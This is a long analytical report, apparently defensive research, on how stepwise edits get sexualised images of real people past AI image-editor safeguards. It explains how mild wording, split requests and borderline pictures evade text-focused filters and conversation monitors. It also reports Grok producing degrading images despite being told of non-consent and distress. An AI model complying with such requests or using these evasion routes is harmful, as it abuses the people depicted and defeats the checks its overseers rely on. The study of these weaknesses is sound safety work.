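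Counting published images cannot show how often requests succeed. Reuters came closer to measuring this by submitting its own requests. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the tests, in which nine reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it invented stories in which that person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed.

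Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. On 27 and 28 January it did so for 29 of 43, or 67%. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the results simply varied. If nothing had changed and the responses were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

The test bears directly on consent because the reporters told Grok that the person hadn't consented, which a filter can't tell from a picture. In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round, they had also warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the image would be used to degrade the person. Grok therefore sometimes complied despite such warnings. These figures don't show whether the warnings made refusal more likely, because they don't include how many of the unsuccessful prompts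 contained one.

Failures were also hard to interpret. Grok replied that a request was inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave an error, did not answer, or produced pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. An outside tester would record that none of these produced a sexualised image of the target, although an error may have nothing to do with safety. Outside tests of chains of edits have the same problem, because a tester cannot always tell a blocked step from a technical fault.

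OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined the same or nearly the same prompts. This was a real difference between companies, but a system that checks text carefully could easily catch these prompts because the user openly described the lack of consent. The refusals reporters received in July 2026 were for a more neutral request. Neither test covers a user who asks for small changes without mentioning consent.

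### Many open tools have no check to get past

Grok belongs to one company, which can restrict it centrally. But on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, anyone can publish a model, along with a "Space", a small web app that lets visitors run a model in their browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined these apps in three ways in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics.

The audit started with the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. A language model then read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% contained a check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the input image. The audit looked only for safeguards that the app's author had written into the code, so it would have missed a filter on an outside service the app used, or a model trained to refuse.

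The second test, which addressed part of that gap, covered nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. The researchers gave each model a picture of a clothed, AI-generated person and one direct request to undress them. Seven of the nine complied. Using an invented person avoided harming anyone, and a model that undresses an invented person will very probably do the same to a real one. One request per model can show that a model is able to make this edit, but not how reliably it does so.

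The third was a set of decoy image-editing Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin set up to record what visitors submitted over a week. They did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, and the apps returned an error every time without generating anything. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset of its answers by hand.

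Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. These made up about 61% of all submissions, and 95% of the people targeted in them were women. Minors were the targets of 6.7% of sexual requests. Only 3.6% of submissions showed recognisable individuals, so nearly all the requests concerned people who were not famous, although some of the pictures may have been AI-generated.

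The 73% figure is strong evidence of demand for sexual edits on these apps, but I don't think it is a reliable minimum for image editing in general. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because their apps did not advertise sexual content. However, visitors who got an error may have tried again with different words, and removing duplicates would not remove reworded requests. Visitors with a sexual aim may also have been more persistent than those who wanted a background removed, or may have come because mainstream editors had refused them.

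The decoy could not have captured an edit chain either, because it never gave visitors a first result to build on. To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers also recorded no accounts or device details, so they could not link two requests from the same person. A tool that returned harmless edits and kept a temporary session number would yield more information, but it would raise harder ethical questions because the researchers would be editing photos of people who had not agreed to it.

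For apps with no safeguards, the first step is to add an output check, or to remove apps that will undress someone on request, before looking for drift across several requests. The project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) says that in August the organisation built a prototype that tests apps automatically, ran it on Hugging Face, and found Spaces that could produce undressed images of people. A letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) says the company has reportedly acknowledged a gap in some developers' adoption of safeguards and said it is working on it.

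These apps also limit what better checks at the large companies can achieve. A determined user whom ChatGPT refuses can go to an unmoderated Space and ask directly. Blocking harmful chains of stepwise requests on mainstream tools would still matter because those tools are familiar and easy to use, but some of the abuse would probably move elsewhere.

### No public record follows one photo through a full chain

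The evidence so far shows that many people want these images and that systems with weak safeguards provide them on request. Measuring stepwise edits would require a record of successive requests on the same photo and their results, in order. No public dataset or court filing appears to contain such records for a substantial number of photos, but a few sources describe parts of these sequences.

The clearest example of an edit chain comes from a lawsuit, which alleges that users had Grok alter an already altered picture of Ashley St. Clair. The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk's xAI* describes the alleged later edits, in which users asked for tattoos and a change to her body size. The alleged series was humiliating, but the later edits did not obviously expose more of her, so an exposure score might have barely changed after the first image. Comparing the result with the source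 photo could reveal the changes only if the comparison covered the body as well as the clothing.

St. Clair also alleges that she objected publicly and that Grok replied that it would not use or alter her images without consent, but that further images followed. If the allegation is accurate, Grok's promise did not change how it handled other users' requests.

One of the Reuters tests comes closer to a series of increasingly severe requests. A reporter uploaded a colleague's photo, obtained a swimwear image and then asked in the same conversation for more degrading versions. Grok supplied them, and continued after the reporter wrote that the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying. But the first request already asked for swimwear and openly described the man's discomfort, so the conversation did not start with harmless-looking steps. It is also unclear from the account whether Grok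 edited its previous result each time or the original photo.

Berger Montague describes a complaint alleging that requests to Grok became more explicit as the trend spread in early January. That could happen without stepwise editing if each user made one request about a different photo and later users asked for more explicit images than earlier ones had. The complaint alleges one request involving the plaintiff's own photo.

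A second-hand account by Zeale is more suggestive. According to Zeale, researchers at Copyleaks, which sells AI-detection software, found that requests often escalated within public threads. These threads could contain chains, in which one user edits an image that another obtained, or separate edits of the original photo, each more extreme than the last, or both. Telling these apart requires knowing which image each edit started from.

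Researchers could reconstruct part of this from X, where replies are linked to the posts they answer, if the posts are still online. They would miss private conversations on Grok's app and website, and anything a user saved and uploaded elsewhere. X and xAI have better records, and they have committed to giving the Canadian commissioner an annual third-party audit of their safeguards, including statistics on how well they work. The commissioner's recommendation does not specify whether auditors should count single requests or whole sessions.

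## Do small steps get through more often than one direct request, and why?

Small steps succeed somewhat more often than one direct request against commercial image editors, according to the most direct comparison available. They succeed less often against open models, which anyone can download and run, because those models have no filter to get past and many of them fail partway through a series of instructions. The advantage against commercial editors probably comes from the checks on text. The wording stays mild while the picture becomes more harmful, and the systems researchers have tested react more strongly to words than to pictures, with plainly sexual pictures the main exception.

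### Several routes to the same forbidden image

A fair comparison requires the small steps and the direct request to have the same target image. Otherwise, the steps could look more successful only because their target was milder. Lee and colleagues built their UniSAFE benchmark around this requirement. They started with 781 descriptions of images that a model should not produce, in seven categories of harm, and turned each description into several tasks that could all lead to the same image.

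In the direct-request task, the model is asked to generate the forbidden image from a full text description. In the single-edit task, it gets a harmless picture and one instruction that would turn the picture into the forbidden image. In the multi-turn task, it first generates a harmless picture from text and then edits it three times, each time starting from its previous result. A Gemini model wrote the instructions. Two human reviewers checked that each script could plausibly lead to its target, and a third settled disagreements.

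The instruction for a single edit is already mild, since it avoids explicit terms and becomes harmful only in combination with the picture. Comparing direct requests with single edits therefore shows roughly what happens when the text is no longer harmful by itself, and comparing single edits with chains shows what further turns add. Even the direct requests are not as blunt as they could be, because each one places the forbidden element in a plausible scene.

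Three AI models, from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, judged whether the final image was harmful and rated its severity from 0 to 3. The published rate is the average of their verdicts. People who rated a sample of the results largely agreed with them, with a correlation of 0.96 across 20 combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that the judges rank models and tasks much as people would, but weaker evidence that they can measure a difference of two percentage points between two tasks.

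### Most of the commercial gain comes from milder wording

The table shows the share of targets for which each model produced a harmful image. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are commercial systems, and the other four are open models.

| Model | Direct request | Single edit | Chain of three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | 53.9% |
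| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | 60.2% |
| UniLiP | 60.5% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 17.4% |

For both commercial systems, the chain did 2.3 points better than the single edit. That difference is about one standard error for two samples of 781, so chance could easily produce it, although the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because the same targets appear in both tasks. When scored by the OpenAI judge, the chain did slightly worse than the single edit for both systems. The severity ratings hardly changed either, from 0.96 to 0.97 for GPT-5 and from 1.72 to 1.73 for Gemini.

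The difference between the direct request and the chain is more convincing. The increase is 4.9 points for GPT-5 and 9.9 for Gemini, and all three judges found one for both systems. The human raters also rated the chains as more severe than the direct requests. But the single edit already accounts for about half of GPT-5's increase and three quarters of Gemini's, so most of the advantage came from leaving the harm out of the text. Dividing the work into more steps contributed only a small and uncertain part.

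One reason for the small gain may be that UniSAFE measures only limit chains. The output check examines much the same final picture whether the user makes one request or several, so splitting the request can weaken the check on the text but does little to weaken the check on the finished image. In a consent chain, the final picture breaks no absolute limit, so the output check has nothing to catch and the gain from splitting could be much larger.

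The benchmark is also limited as evidence about photos of real people. Its chains begin with a picture the model generated, so they don't test any stricter rules a provider applies to uploaded photos. Each score averages over categories such as violence, forged documents and copyright, and sexual images make up one seventh of it. Lee and colleagues found that models did comparatively well on sexual content and worst on some kinds of violence and on illicit activities, so the increase for sexual images could be smaller than the average, or absent.

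The chains also follow scripts written in advance. A person would look at each result before deciding what to ask for next and could correct an edit that went wrong. The measured success rate of chains is therefore probably too low, although a person could also adapt a direct request.

GPT-5's rate of 26.4% on direct requests is compatible with the rate of about 1% that OpenAI reports for its newer image system. OpenAI counted violations of its own policies, whereas the UniSAFE judges applied a separate list of harms to different prompts. Comparing the columns is more informative than looking at any one figure.

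### Weak editors often fail to finish the chain

Lee and colleagues tested eight open models on all three tasks. All eight produced fewer harmful images through the chain than through the direct request, and all but BAGEL and UniLiP also produced fewer through the chain than through the single edit. None showed any sign of a working filter.

Splitting a request makes little sense without a filter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a direct request passes the checks with probability *a*, and the editor then produces the requested image with probability *c*. The request succeeds with probability *a* × *c*. In a chain of *n* independent steps, if each step passes the checks with probability *b* and the editor then carries it out correctly with probability *d*, the chain succeeds with probability (*b* × *d*)ⁿ.

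The next table uses invented numbers for a chain of three steps. In every row, the editor carries out a direct request 90% of the time. In rows with a filter, the filter stops 70% of direct requests but only 5% of the milder steps.

| Editor's success on each step | Filter | Direct request succeeds | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 90% | 73% |
| 90% | Present | 27% | 63% |
| 60% | None | 90% | 22% |
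| 60% | Present | 27% | 19% |

The chain succeeds more often than the direct request only in the second row, where the editor is capable and the filter is much stricter about direct requests than about steps. With a weak editor, the chain succeeds less often even when the filter blocks few of its steps. The example overstates the success of limit chains, because their last step must also pass the output check and would be refused more often than the earlier ones.

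Tests with ordinary edits support the idea that weak models fail for reasons unrelated to safety. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a range of editors through 100 sequences of eight edits each. An AI judge scored every turn from 0 to 10 on following the instruction and, separately, on preserving the rest of the picture. Once either score fell below 6, every later turn in that sequence counted as zero, so an editor's averages fall quickly when it fails early in its sequences.

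OmniGen2's average score for following instructions fell from 6.75 after the first edit to 3.02 after the third and 1.52 after the fourth. UniSAFE's chains contain three edits, so OmniGen2 would often have made mistakes before reaching the harmful result, which is consistent with its drop from 44.9% to 17.4%. Google's Nano Banana Pro still scored 9.63 after three edits, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 8.65.

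The explanation doesn't account for every result. BAGEL averaged 6.48 after three edits, compared with 8.67 for a recent Qwen editor. Yet in UniSAFE, BAGEL produced a larger share of harmful images with a chain of edits than with a single edit, while Qwen-Image's share was slightly smaller with the chain. The two benchmarks used different versions of Qwen and different kinds of edits, which may partly explain this.

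Lee and colleagues also suspect that open models often don't understand the more complex tasks and produce something arbitrary that happens to be safe. They found that open models' harmful results on these tasks were less often severe, which fits this explanation but also others. A more direct test would run harmless chains of the same length on each model and count how many reach the intended result. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the share of sessions in which every edit up to a given turn succeeded. If a model completes only 30% of harmless chains, a harmful-image rate of 17% would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

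An open model's low score on chains is therefore likely to rise as the model gets better at editing, so it should not count as a safety feature. Users of an open model also have little reason to work in steps, since the direct request works more often.

### In a chain, the evidence moves from the text to the image

The commercial results need a different explanation, which Yang and colleagues offer. Their EditSafetyBench benchmark pairs every picture with the same fixed instructions, so any difference in how a system treats two pictures must come from the pictures. As described in the first section, Gemini and GPT refused most edits with harmful wording but fewer than a quarter of neutral edits to unsafe pictures.

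When the wording was harmful, the gap between safe and unsafe pictures was only 0.4 percentage points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT. When the wording was neutral, the gap widened to 13.6 and 15.7 points. The picture therefore has some effect on both systems, but the wording matters more.

Yang and colleagues scored the same requests with OpenAI's moderation service, which rates text and images for risk. Unsafe pictures with neutral instructions had an average risk score of 0.195, compared with 0.113 for safe pictures with harmful instructions, yet the editors blocked the second group far more often. Software that can detect the risk in the picture was therefore available, although the average hides large differences between kinds of content.

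GPT's decisions also depended on wording. It refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in 33% of cases, even though the moderation service gave both the same score. Yang and colleagues suggest that certain keywords trigger a refusal. If so, a chain of small edits has an advantage even when the user isn't trying to avoid the filter, because someone asking for a modest change has less reason to use those words.

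A picture's context can make the text check stricter. GPT refused 81.6% of the harmfully worded edits on the benchmark's main set, but only 68.5% on 200 ordinary photographs unrelated to any risk category. Gemini's refusal rate showed no such drop. The source photo in an edit chain is usually ordinary too.

In this benchmark, Gemini and GPT allowed edits to AI-generated pictures about as often as edits to pictures made by people, with rates differing by less than two points. Neither was much stricter with pictures it had generated itself, or much more lenient because it had already approved them.

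In ordinary use too, later requests often make sense only alongside the picture. *What to Edit Next* (2026) examined 100,000 pairs of consecutive requests from image-creation conversations in the Qwen app. In 80.1% of the pairs, the follow-up edit depended on something visible in the latest image that the previous request did not reveal. The study compared each edit with only one earlier request, so a check that read the full conversation would have somewhat more context. The figure suggests that missing context is normal for a check that reads only the newest instruction, so short or vague wording can't serve as a warning sign.

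These findings suggest a plausible mechanism. As a chain of edits continues, the result becomes harder to predict from the instructions and easier to predict from the picture, but the checks give the picture less weight. The evidence is indirect, though. The neutral instructions in EditSafetyBench were to improve quality, change brightness or crop the image, and none changed the person's clothing. A request to alter clothing is less neutral, and a system might refuse it more often. The benchmark also records whether a system allowed an edit, not whether the resulting image was harmful.

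The protection against harmful wording comes mostly from the service, not the model. Yang and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen editor through the company's online service and as a downloaded copy of the model behind it. The service blocked 6.8% of requests and the downloaded copy blocked none. Any checks a provider adds to its online service, including checks for chains of edits, will be missing from a copy that someone runs at home.

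### Plainly sexual images are the exception

Whether a picture was safe affected the systems' decisions most when the category was sexual content. Yang and colleagues measured how much more often each system allowed edits to safe pictures than to unsafe ones in the same category. For sexual content, the gap was 40.7 points for Gemini, 45.6 for GPT and 57.8 for Alibaba's online service. In most other categories the gap was small, and in some it was negative. For example, GPT allowed edits to hateful pictures slightly more often than edits to safe pictures on similar themes.

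These figures combine all nine instructions, three of which were harmfully worded, but they still give a minimum refusal rate for the six harmlessly worded ones. Gemini allowed 24.4% of all requests on sexual pictures. Even if every allowed request was harmlessly worded, Gemini must have refused at least 63% of the harmlessly worded requests. The same calculation gives at least 78% for GPT. Averaged over all categories of unsafe pictures, however, each system refused less than a quarter of harmlessly worded requests.

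Yang and colleagues attribute this to nudity detectors, which developers have been improving for more than a decade. UniSAFE also reports relatively good results on sexual content. Safety checks should therefore be more likely to stop a chain of edits towards nudity once a picture is plainly sexual, either when they examine the output or when the user uploads it again for another edit.

This is reassuring about limit chains but much less so about consent chains. The benchmark deliberately used the clearest examples, so its good results are little evidence of how a detector would handle a picture of a woman in revealing swimwear. Providers whose detector responds strongly to nudity may even think they have covered sexualised edits in general. The mechanism described above, in which the text is mild and the picture looks acceptable by itself, applies most fully to images that fall just short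 of what such a detector recognises.

Both benchmarks tested models older than those now in use. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and a small version of OpenAI's GPT Image 1, while Lee and colleagues used the same Gemini image model and GPT-5. OpenAI's newer check, which examines the image and prompt together, targets the weakness that EditSafetyBench exposed, so the gap between text and image may be narrower today. Finding out would require repeating the test on current systems, ideally with clothing edits and borderline pictures added.

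### Newer editors keep a picture stable for longer

Declining image quality used to limit how many edits could be chained in practice. Each edit introduces small errors, and the next edit starts from a picture that contains them. After several turns, the colours shift, fine textures turn harsh or blurred, and parts of the picture that nobody asked to edit change too. This happens because developers mostly train editing models on clean pictures, but in a chain the model works on its own output.

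Several methods published in 2026 reduce this problem. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) trained an open editor on series of ten edits in which it worked from its own previous results. The training was guided by a second model, which was always given the original picture and all the instructions so far, combined into one, so errors from earlier turns did not affect its guidance.

An AI judge rated how well the editor preserved everything the instructions did not mention across 252 chains of ten edits to real photographs. The average was 3.85 out of 5 with the extra training and 3.03 without it. Image quality rose from 2.73 to 3.19. The training took about four and a half hours on one high-end processor, so small groups can do it too.

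*MT Forcing* (2026), by Chen, Wang and colleagues, describes a related method for training an image editor. Over eight edits, the visual quality of the editor's images stayed between 4.20 and 4.35 on a five-point scale. Without the new training, it fell from 4.09 to 3.03. On the eighth edit, the editor scored 9.17 out of 10 for following instructions with the training and 4.52 without it.

Commercial editors still lose some quality over long chains. In the largest comparison in *MTEdit*, which covered 5,000 sequences, Google's Nano Banana 2 fell from a score of 4.32 after one edit to 3.70 after eight, and GPT Image 2 fell from 4.28 to 3.83. The loss was slight after four edits, when both still scored above 4.1, and a chain of clothing edits may need no more than three or four.

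These results are less certain to hold for photos of people. Most of the edits in *ACEdit* involved adding, removing, recolouring or replacing objects. None of the scores specifically measures facial likeness. Dorfman and colleagues note that long chains cause less damage when each edit replaces the main subject and the background, because the editor then creates new content and has little to preserve. A chain of clothing edits is harder because every edit has to preserve the face, body and surroundings. Even so, a provider can no longer rely on the image degrading badly before a chain reaches a harmful result.

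### Retrying may work as well as splitting

UniSAFE compares a chain of four requests, including the one that generates the first picture, with a single direct request. This favours the chain, because a user could also make the direct request four times. For GPT-5, the chain's advantage was 4.9 points, and the direct request failed on 73.6% of targets. Three more direct attempts would match the chain if they succeeded on about one in 15 of those failed targets. For Gemini, the figure is about one in six. The published results don't show whether retries would achieve this, so they can't establish that splitting a request works better than repeating it.

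Retries can add up even against a low miss rate. With the 1.09% that OpenAI reported for Images 2.5 Sunburst, the chance of at least one unsafe image in 20 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0109)²⁰ ≈ 0.20, or about 20%.

Independence is doubtful, however, because the rate is an average over many different prompts, and some are probably much more likely to get through than others. In EditSafetyBench, GPT always refused one harmful instruction but allowed another a third of the time. This is only a hint, because the test varied the pictures and did not repeat identical requests. If the misses are concentrated on certain requests, repeating a request that the system reliably refuses achieves nothing.

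The table shows three ways in which misses could be distributed. All of them produce the same average of 1.09% on the first attempt.

| Distribution of misses | Chance of a miss within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1.09% chance each time | 20% |
| One request in 20 has a 21.8% chance each time, the rest have none | 5% |
| 1.09% of requests always get through, the rest never do | 1.09% |

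A user who picks one request at random from OpenAI's test set and keeps repeating it has at most a 20% chance of getting it through. Repeating helps most when every request has the same small chance of success, so the total is lower if some requests get through more often than others. This user's actual chance is between 1% and 20%, and OpenAI could narrow that range by running each of its test prompts several times.

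The maximum doesn't hold for someone who changes the request after each refusal, because their attempts aren't repeated random draws. They may gradually find the requests that the checks handle worst. This produces a series of related requests about one photo, but a per-request check evaluates each one separately.

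## Can a check that reads the whole conversation catch the drift?

A check that reads the whole conversation can catch drift when the user's words show where the edits are heading, but it helps much less when every instruction is mild and the evidence is in the pictures. On text conversations, the best checks separate harmful sessions from harmless ones almost perfectly, although the tests are easier than they look. The closest test with images covers hateful picture stories. Nobody appears to have published a test on clothing edits to a real person's photo.

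### Rereading the transcript or keeping a running score

One design has a model reread the full transcript before each new image and decide whether the session is heading towards something forbidden. It can connect a vague instruction at turn four with something the user wrote at turn one, but it has more to read at every turn.

The alternative is a running score. A model rates only the newest turn, and the system adds that rating to a total that it carries forward. A common version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, dates from 1954:

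S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the risk of turn t on a scale from 0 to 1, S is the running score, which starts at zero, and k is the risk of a typical harmless turn. A turn with risk above k raises the score, and one with risk below k lowers it, but never below zero.

In this invented example, k is 0.20, the system raises an alarm when the running score reaches 0.70, and a per-request check blocks any turn with a risk of 0.60 or more.

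| Turn | Risk of the turn | Risk minus k | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The per-request check passes all four turns, but the running score triggers the alarm at turn four. If the system calculates the score before it releases the fourth picture, it can withhold that picture, though the user still has the first three.

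The choice of k determines who else triggers the alarm. If a clothing retailer's edits all had a risk of 0.30, the sum would grow by 0.10 per turn and reach 0.70 at turn seven, even if the last picture were no more revealing than the first. *SafeDream* (2026), which applies a cumulative sum to multi-turn attacks on chatbots, sets the baseline to the average for harmless conversations. For an image editor, that average should come from ordinary clothing edits, because sessions about landscapes would make it too low.

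*SafeDream* also defines a grey zone just below the alarm level, where the system runs a further check instead of waiting for more evidence. An image editor could similarly update a running score that takes little compute at every turn, and reread the whole conversation only when the score falls in the grey zone.

A running score works only if the ratings rise above the baseline once a chain begins. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor of this kind raised an alarm in 12.1% of the text conversations that ended in a successful attack and in 15.1% of the others. An edit chain could easily cause the same failure if the ratings come from the request text, because the wording stays mild throughout. Each rating would then stay close to the baseline k, and the score would barely grow.

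### A harmful session with no harmful turn

The fullest treatment of this problem for text is by Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a paper from July. They call it Conversational Risk Accumulation and define it with three conditions:

y = 1, max g(t_i) < τ, and max G(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)) ≥ θ

The label y is 1 if the session as a whole violates a policy. The score g covers each turn t_i alone and must stay below a turn threshold τ for every turn. The score G also covers the earlier turns and must reach a session threshold θ at least once.

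The consent chain in the first section fits this definition because only the series as a whole is a violation. A limit chain normally doesn't fit it, because the last picture exceeds the limit on its own.

The third condition is weak on its own, because a score that gave every session the maximum value would satisfy it. A useful test also measures how often G reaches θ in harmless sessions.

Mishra and colleagues propose calculating G from three signals. The first is how far the conversation has drifted from the user's initial aim. Software converts that aim and a summary of the conversation so far into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), then computes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 0 when the two match and grows as the topic moves away.

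The second signal is accumulated information. The system records what the chatbot has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. A person has six attributes: name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each disclosure adds a weight, from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones. The system multiplies each entity's weight by the square of the share of its attributes disclosed so far, adds up the results and divides by the maximum possible weight. Squaring makes a nearly complete profile count for far more than a few scattered facts. The multiplier is 0.11 when two of the six attributes have been disclosed and 0.69 when five have.

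The remaining signal is growing compliance. The system fits a straight line to the chatbot's refusals over the last six turns and reverses the sign of the slope, so a falling refusal rate gives a positive value. It detects refusals crudely, by matching keywords. On 200 excerpts, the keyword signal agreed with the safety labels of Llama Guard 3, a Meta moderation model, only 11.5% of the time.

The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted average, with default weights of 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for information and 0.20 for compliance. Mishra and colleagues also trained CRA-Net, a neural network with only about 52,000 parameters. It takes the three signals and five other features of each turn, such as the length of the reply, and uses a rule learned in training to update a running risk score as the session goes on.

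### Harmless twins make the test harder

To test these detectors, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 text sessions of eight user turns each. Half are harmful, and each harmful session has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. In the harmful sessions, the user splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, gradually wears down the chatbot's refusals, or collects personal facts about someone. For a second version of the benchmark, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reword the session templates.

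The table gives results as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful session above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Detector | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the three signals | 0.598 | 0.569 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 |
| CRA-Net trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 |

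The three signals hardly work when the system averages them. CRA-Net does much better, but its drop on the reworded sessions suggests that part of its success came from recognising the templates. GPT-4o-mini's perfect result suggests that the sessions are easy for a capable model that reads the text, although it also did the rewording.

CRA-Net also depends heavily on being trained on the right type of attack. Mishra and colleagues trained it on two of the original benchmark's three attack types and tested it on the third. Its AUROC was 1.000 when the held-out type was worn-down refusals, 0.447 for split requests and 0.000 for collected facts, meaning it ranked every harmless session in that last group as riskier than every harmful one. Those harmless sessions discussed historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the name-recognition software found more to record in them than in the sessions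 about invented private individuals. When CRA-Net was trained on four types and tested on a fifth, its average AUROC rose to only 0.628. Clothing edits would also be a type it wasn't trained on.

Mishra and colleagues also measured how early each detector raised an alarm, with its threshold set to catch 90% of harmful sessions in a separate validation set. They describe this measure inconsistently, but the results appear to be the number of turns left in the session. CRA-Net first raised an alarm with 1.83 turns left on average, or at about turn six of eight. The variant that ignores the type of attack did so with 3.65 turns left, but it also flagged 29.2% of harmless sessions, compared with 0.8% for CRA-Net. Much of its extra warning time may come from flagging sessions more readily, whether or not they are harmful.

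The number of turns before detection is less informative for image editing, because the harm from a late alarm depends on which pictures the user already has. A better measure would be the exposure score of the most revealing picture the system released before the alarm.

### A good ranking can still come with a bad threshold

Mishra and colleagues then tested their detectors outside the benchmark, on 750 attacks from the CoSafe dataset and 222 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users. Each conversation had three user turns. CRA-Net's AUROC was 0.919. Two moderation models that read the full transcript, Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's small Qwen3Guard, had AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.997, respectively.

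These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attacks are mostly machine-written and the harm arrives in the last turn instead of building up. Mishra and colleagues describe the attacks as human-written examples of gradual escalation. But *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, reports that GPT-4 expanded single harmful prompts from an existing dataset into three-turn dialogues, with the harmful question at the end. The researchers rewrote a dialogue by hand only when GPT-4's safeguards interfered.

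CoSafe is still partly relevant to edit chains because its final question refers to something named in an earlier turn, so someone who read only that question would miss part of its meaning. Late editing instructions are often incomplete in the same way.

The attacks and the ordinary chats also came from different sources, and Mishra and colleagues removed chats with unsafe keywords. A detector could do well partly by recognising the style of each source.

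AUROC measures only how well a model ranks attacks above ordinary chats, but a working system also needs a threshold. When Mishra and colleagues kept the threshold they had set on their own benchmark, CRA-Net caught 20.7% of the CoSafe attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. Catching 90% of the attacks would have meant flagging 16.2% of the ordinary chats. For Qwen3Guard, the paper gives a false-positive rate of 100% at that level, which is incompatible with the model's AUROC of 0.997.

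In a separate test, the variant of CRA-Net that ignores the type of attack flagged every ordinary chat in a ShareGPT sample at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. A provider using this detector would have to readjust the threshold whenever its mix of users changed. The number of legitimate edits stopped at a given error rate also depends on how rare harmful sessions are.

### Counting turns can pass for detecting harm

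CoSafe also shows why harmful and harmless test sessions need to be the same length. In a public collection based on CoSafe that Mishra and colleagues used, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so a program that only counts turns separates the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.0).

The weighted average of the three signals had an AUROC of 0.9999 on the same data, but this came from the difference in length between the attacks and the ordinary chats. When Mishra and colleagues compared the attacks with 132 ordinary chats that also had three turns, the AUROC fell to 0.083. The average now ranked most ordinary chats as riskier than most attacks, because people change the subject in normal conversation and the drift signal responds to any change of topic.

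A test of edit chains could easily repeat this mistake. If the harmful examples were series of four edits and the harmless ones were single edits, a detector could pass the test by flagging every long session. It would then wrongly flag ordinary customers, because editing in steps is normal.

Each harmful chain should therefore have a harmless twin with the same number of edits and a similar starting photo. The twin should also involve clothing, such as someone trying four winter coats on a photo of themselves, or the detector could learn to flag any mention of a garment. For a consent chain, some twins might need to end in similar swimwear, with evidence earlier in the session that the person shown had agreed, because a detector that flagged both chains would be responding only to skin.

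*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such pairs for conversations about images. Each conversation has three user turns, and its safe and unsafe versions share the same picture. For gradual escalation, the two versions differ only in the third turn. In a second set, the user in the unsafe version states a harmful aim in the first turn and then asks ordinary-looking questions, while the safe version has a harmless first turn and similar follow-ups.

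OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were worse at recognising a harmful aim when it emerged gradually than when the user stated it at the start. On multiple-choice questions about the user's intent in unsafe conversations, GPT 5.2 was right 74.8% of the time for gradual escalation and 94.3% for aims stated at the start. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 82.7% and 96.0% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because the models were more inclined to suspect harm in the stated-aim set, since both did worse on the safe versions of those conversations.

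Liu and colleagues also added five existing defences to an open Qwen model, and none improved all three of intent recognition, caution and helpfulness in both sets. The defence that made the model most cautious in gradual cases barely changed how often it recognised a harmful aim, which rose from 49.0% to 51.6%.

### What carries over from text to pictures

The text signals carry over to image editing to different degrees. The table shows the nearest counterpart of each in an editing session.

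| Signal in a text conversation | Counterpart in an editing session | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the opening aim | Change from the source photo | Images |
| Information disclosed so far | Clothing removed or altered so far | Images, with requests as a guide |
| Falling rate of refusals | Falling rate of refusals | Record of requests and refusals |
| Stated purpose or lack of consent | Stated purpose or lack of consent | Text |

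The drift signal is poorly suited to detecting these edits if it uses only text. A user who changes the background, then the lighting and then the hair moves far from the opening request without exposing anyone. A series of small changes to one dress can gradually expose the person, but it stays on the same topic and could produce a low drift score.

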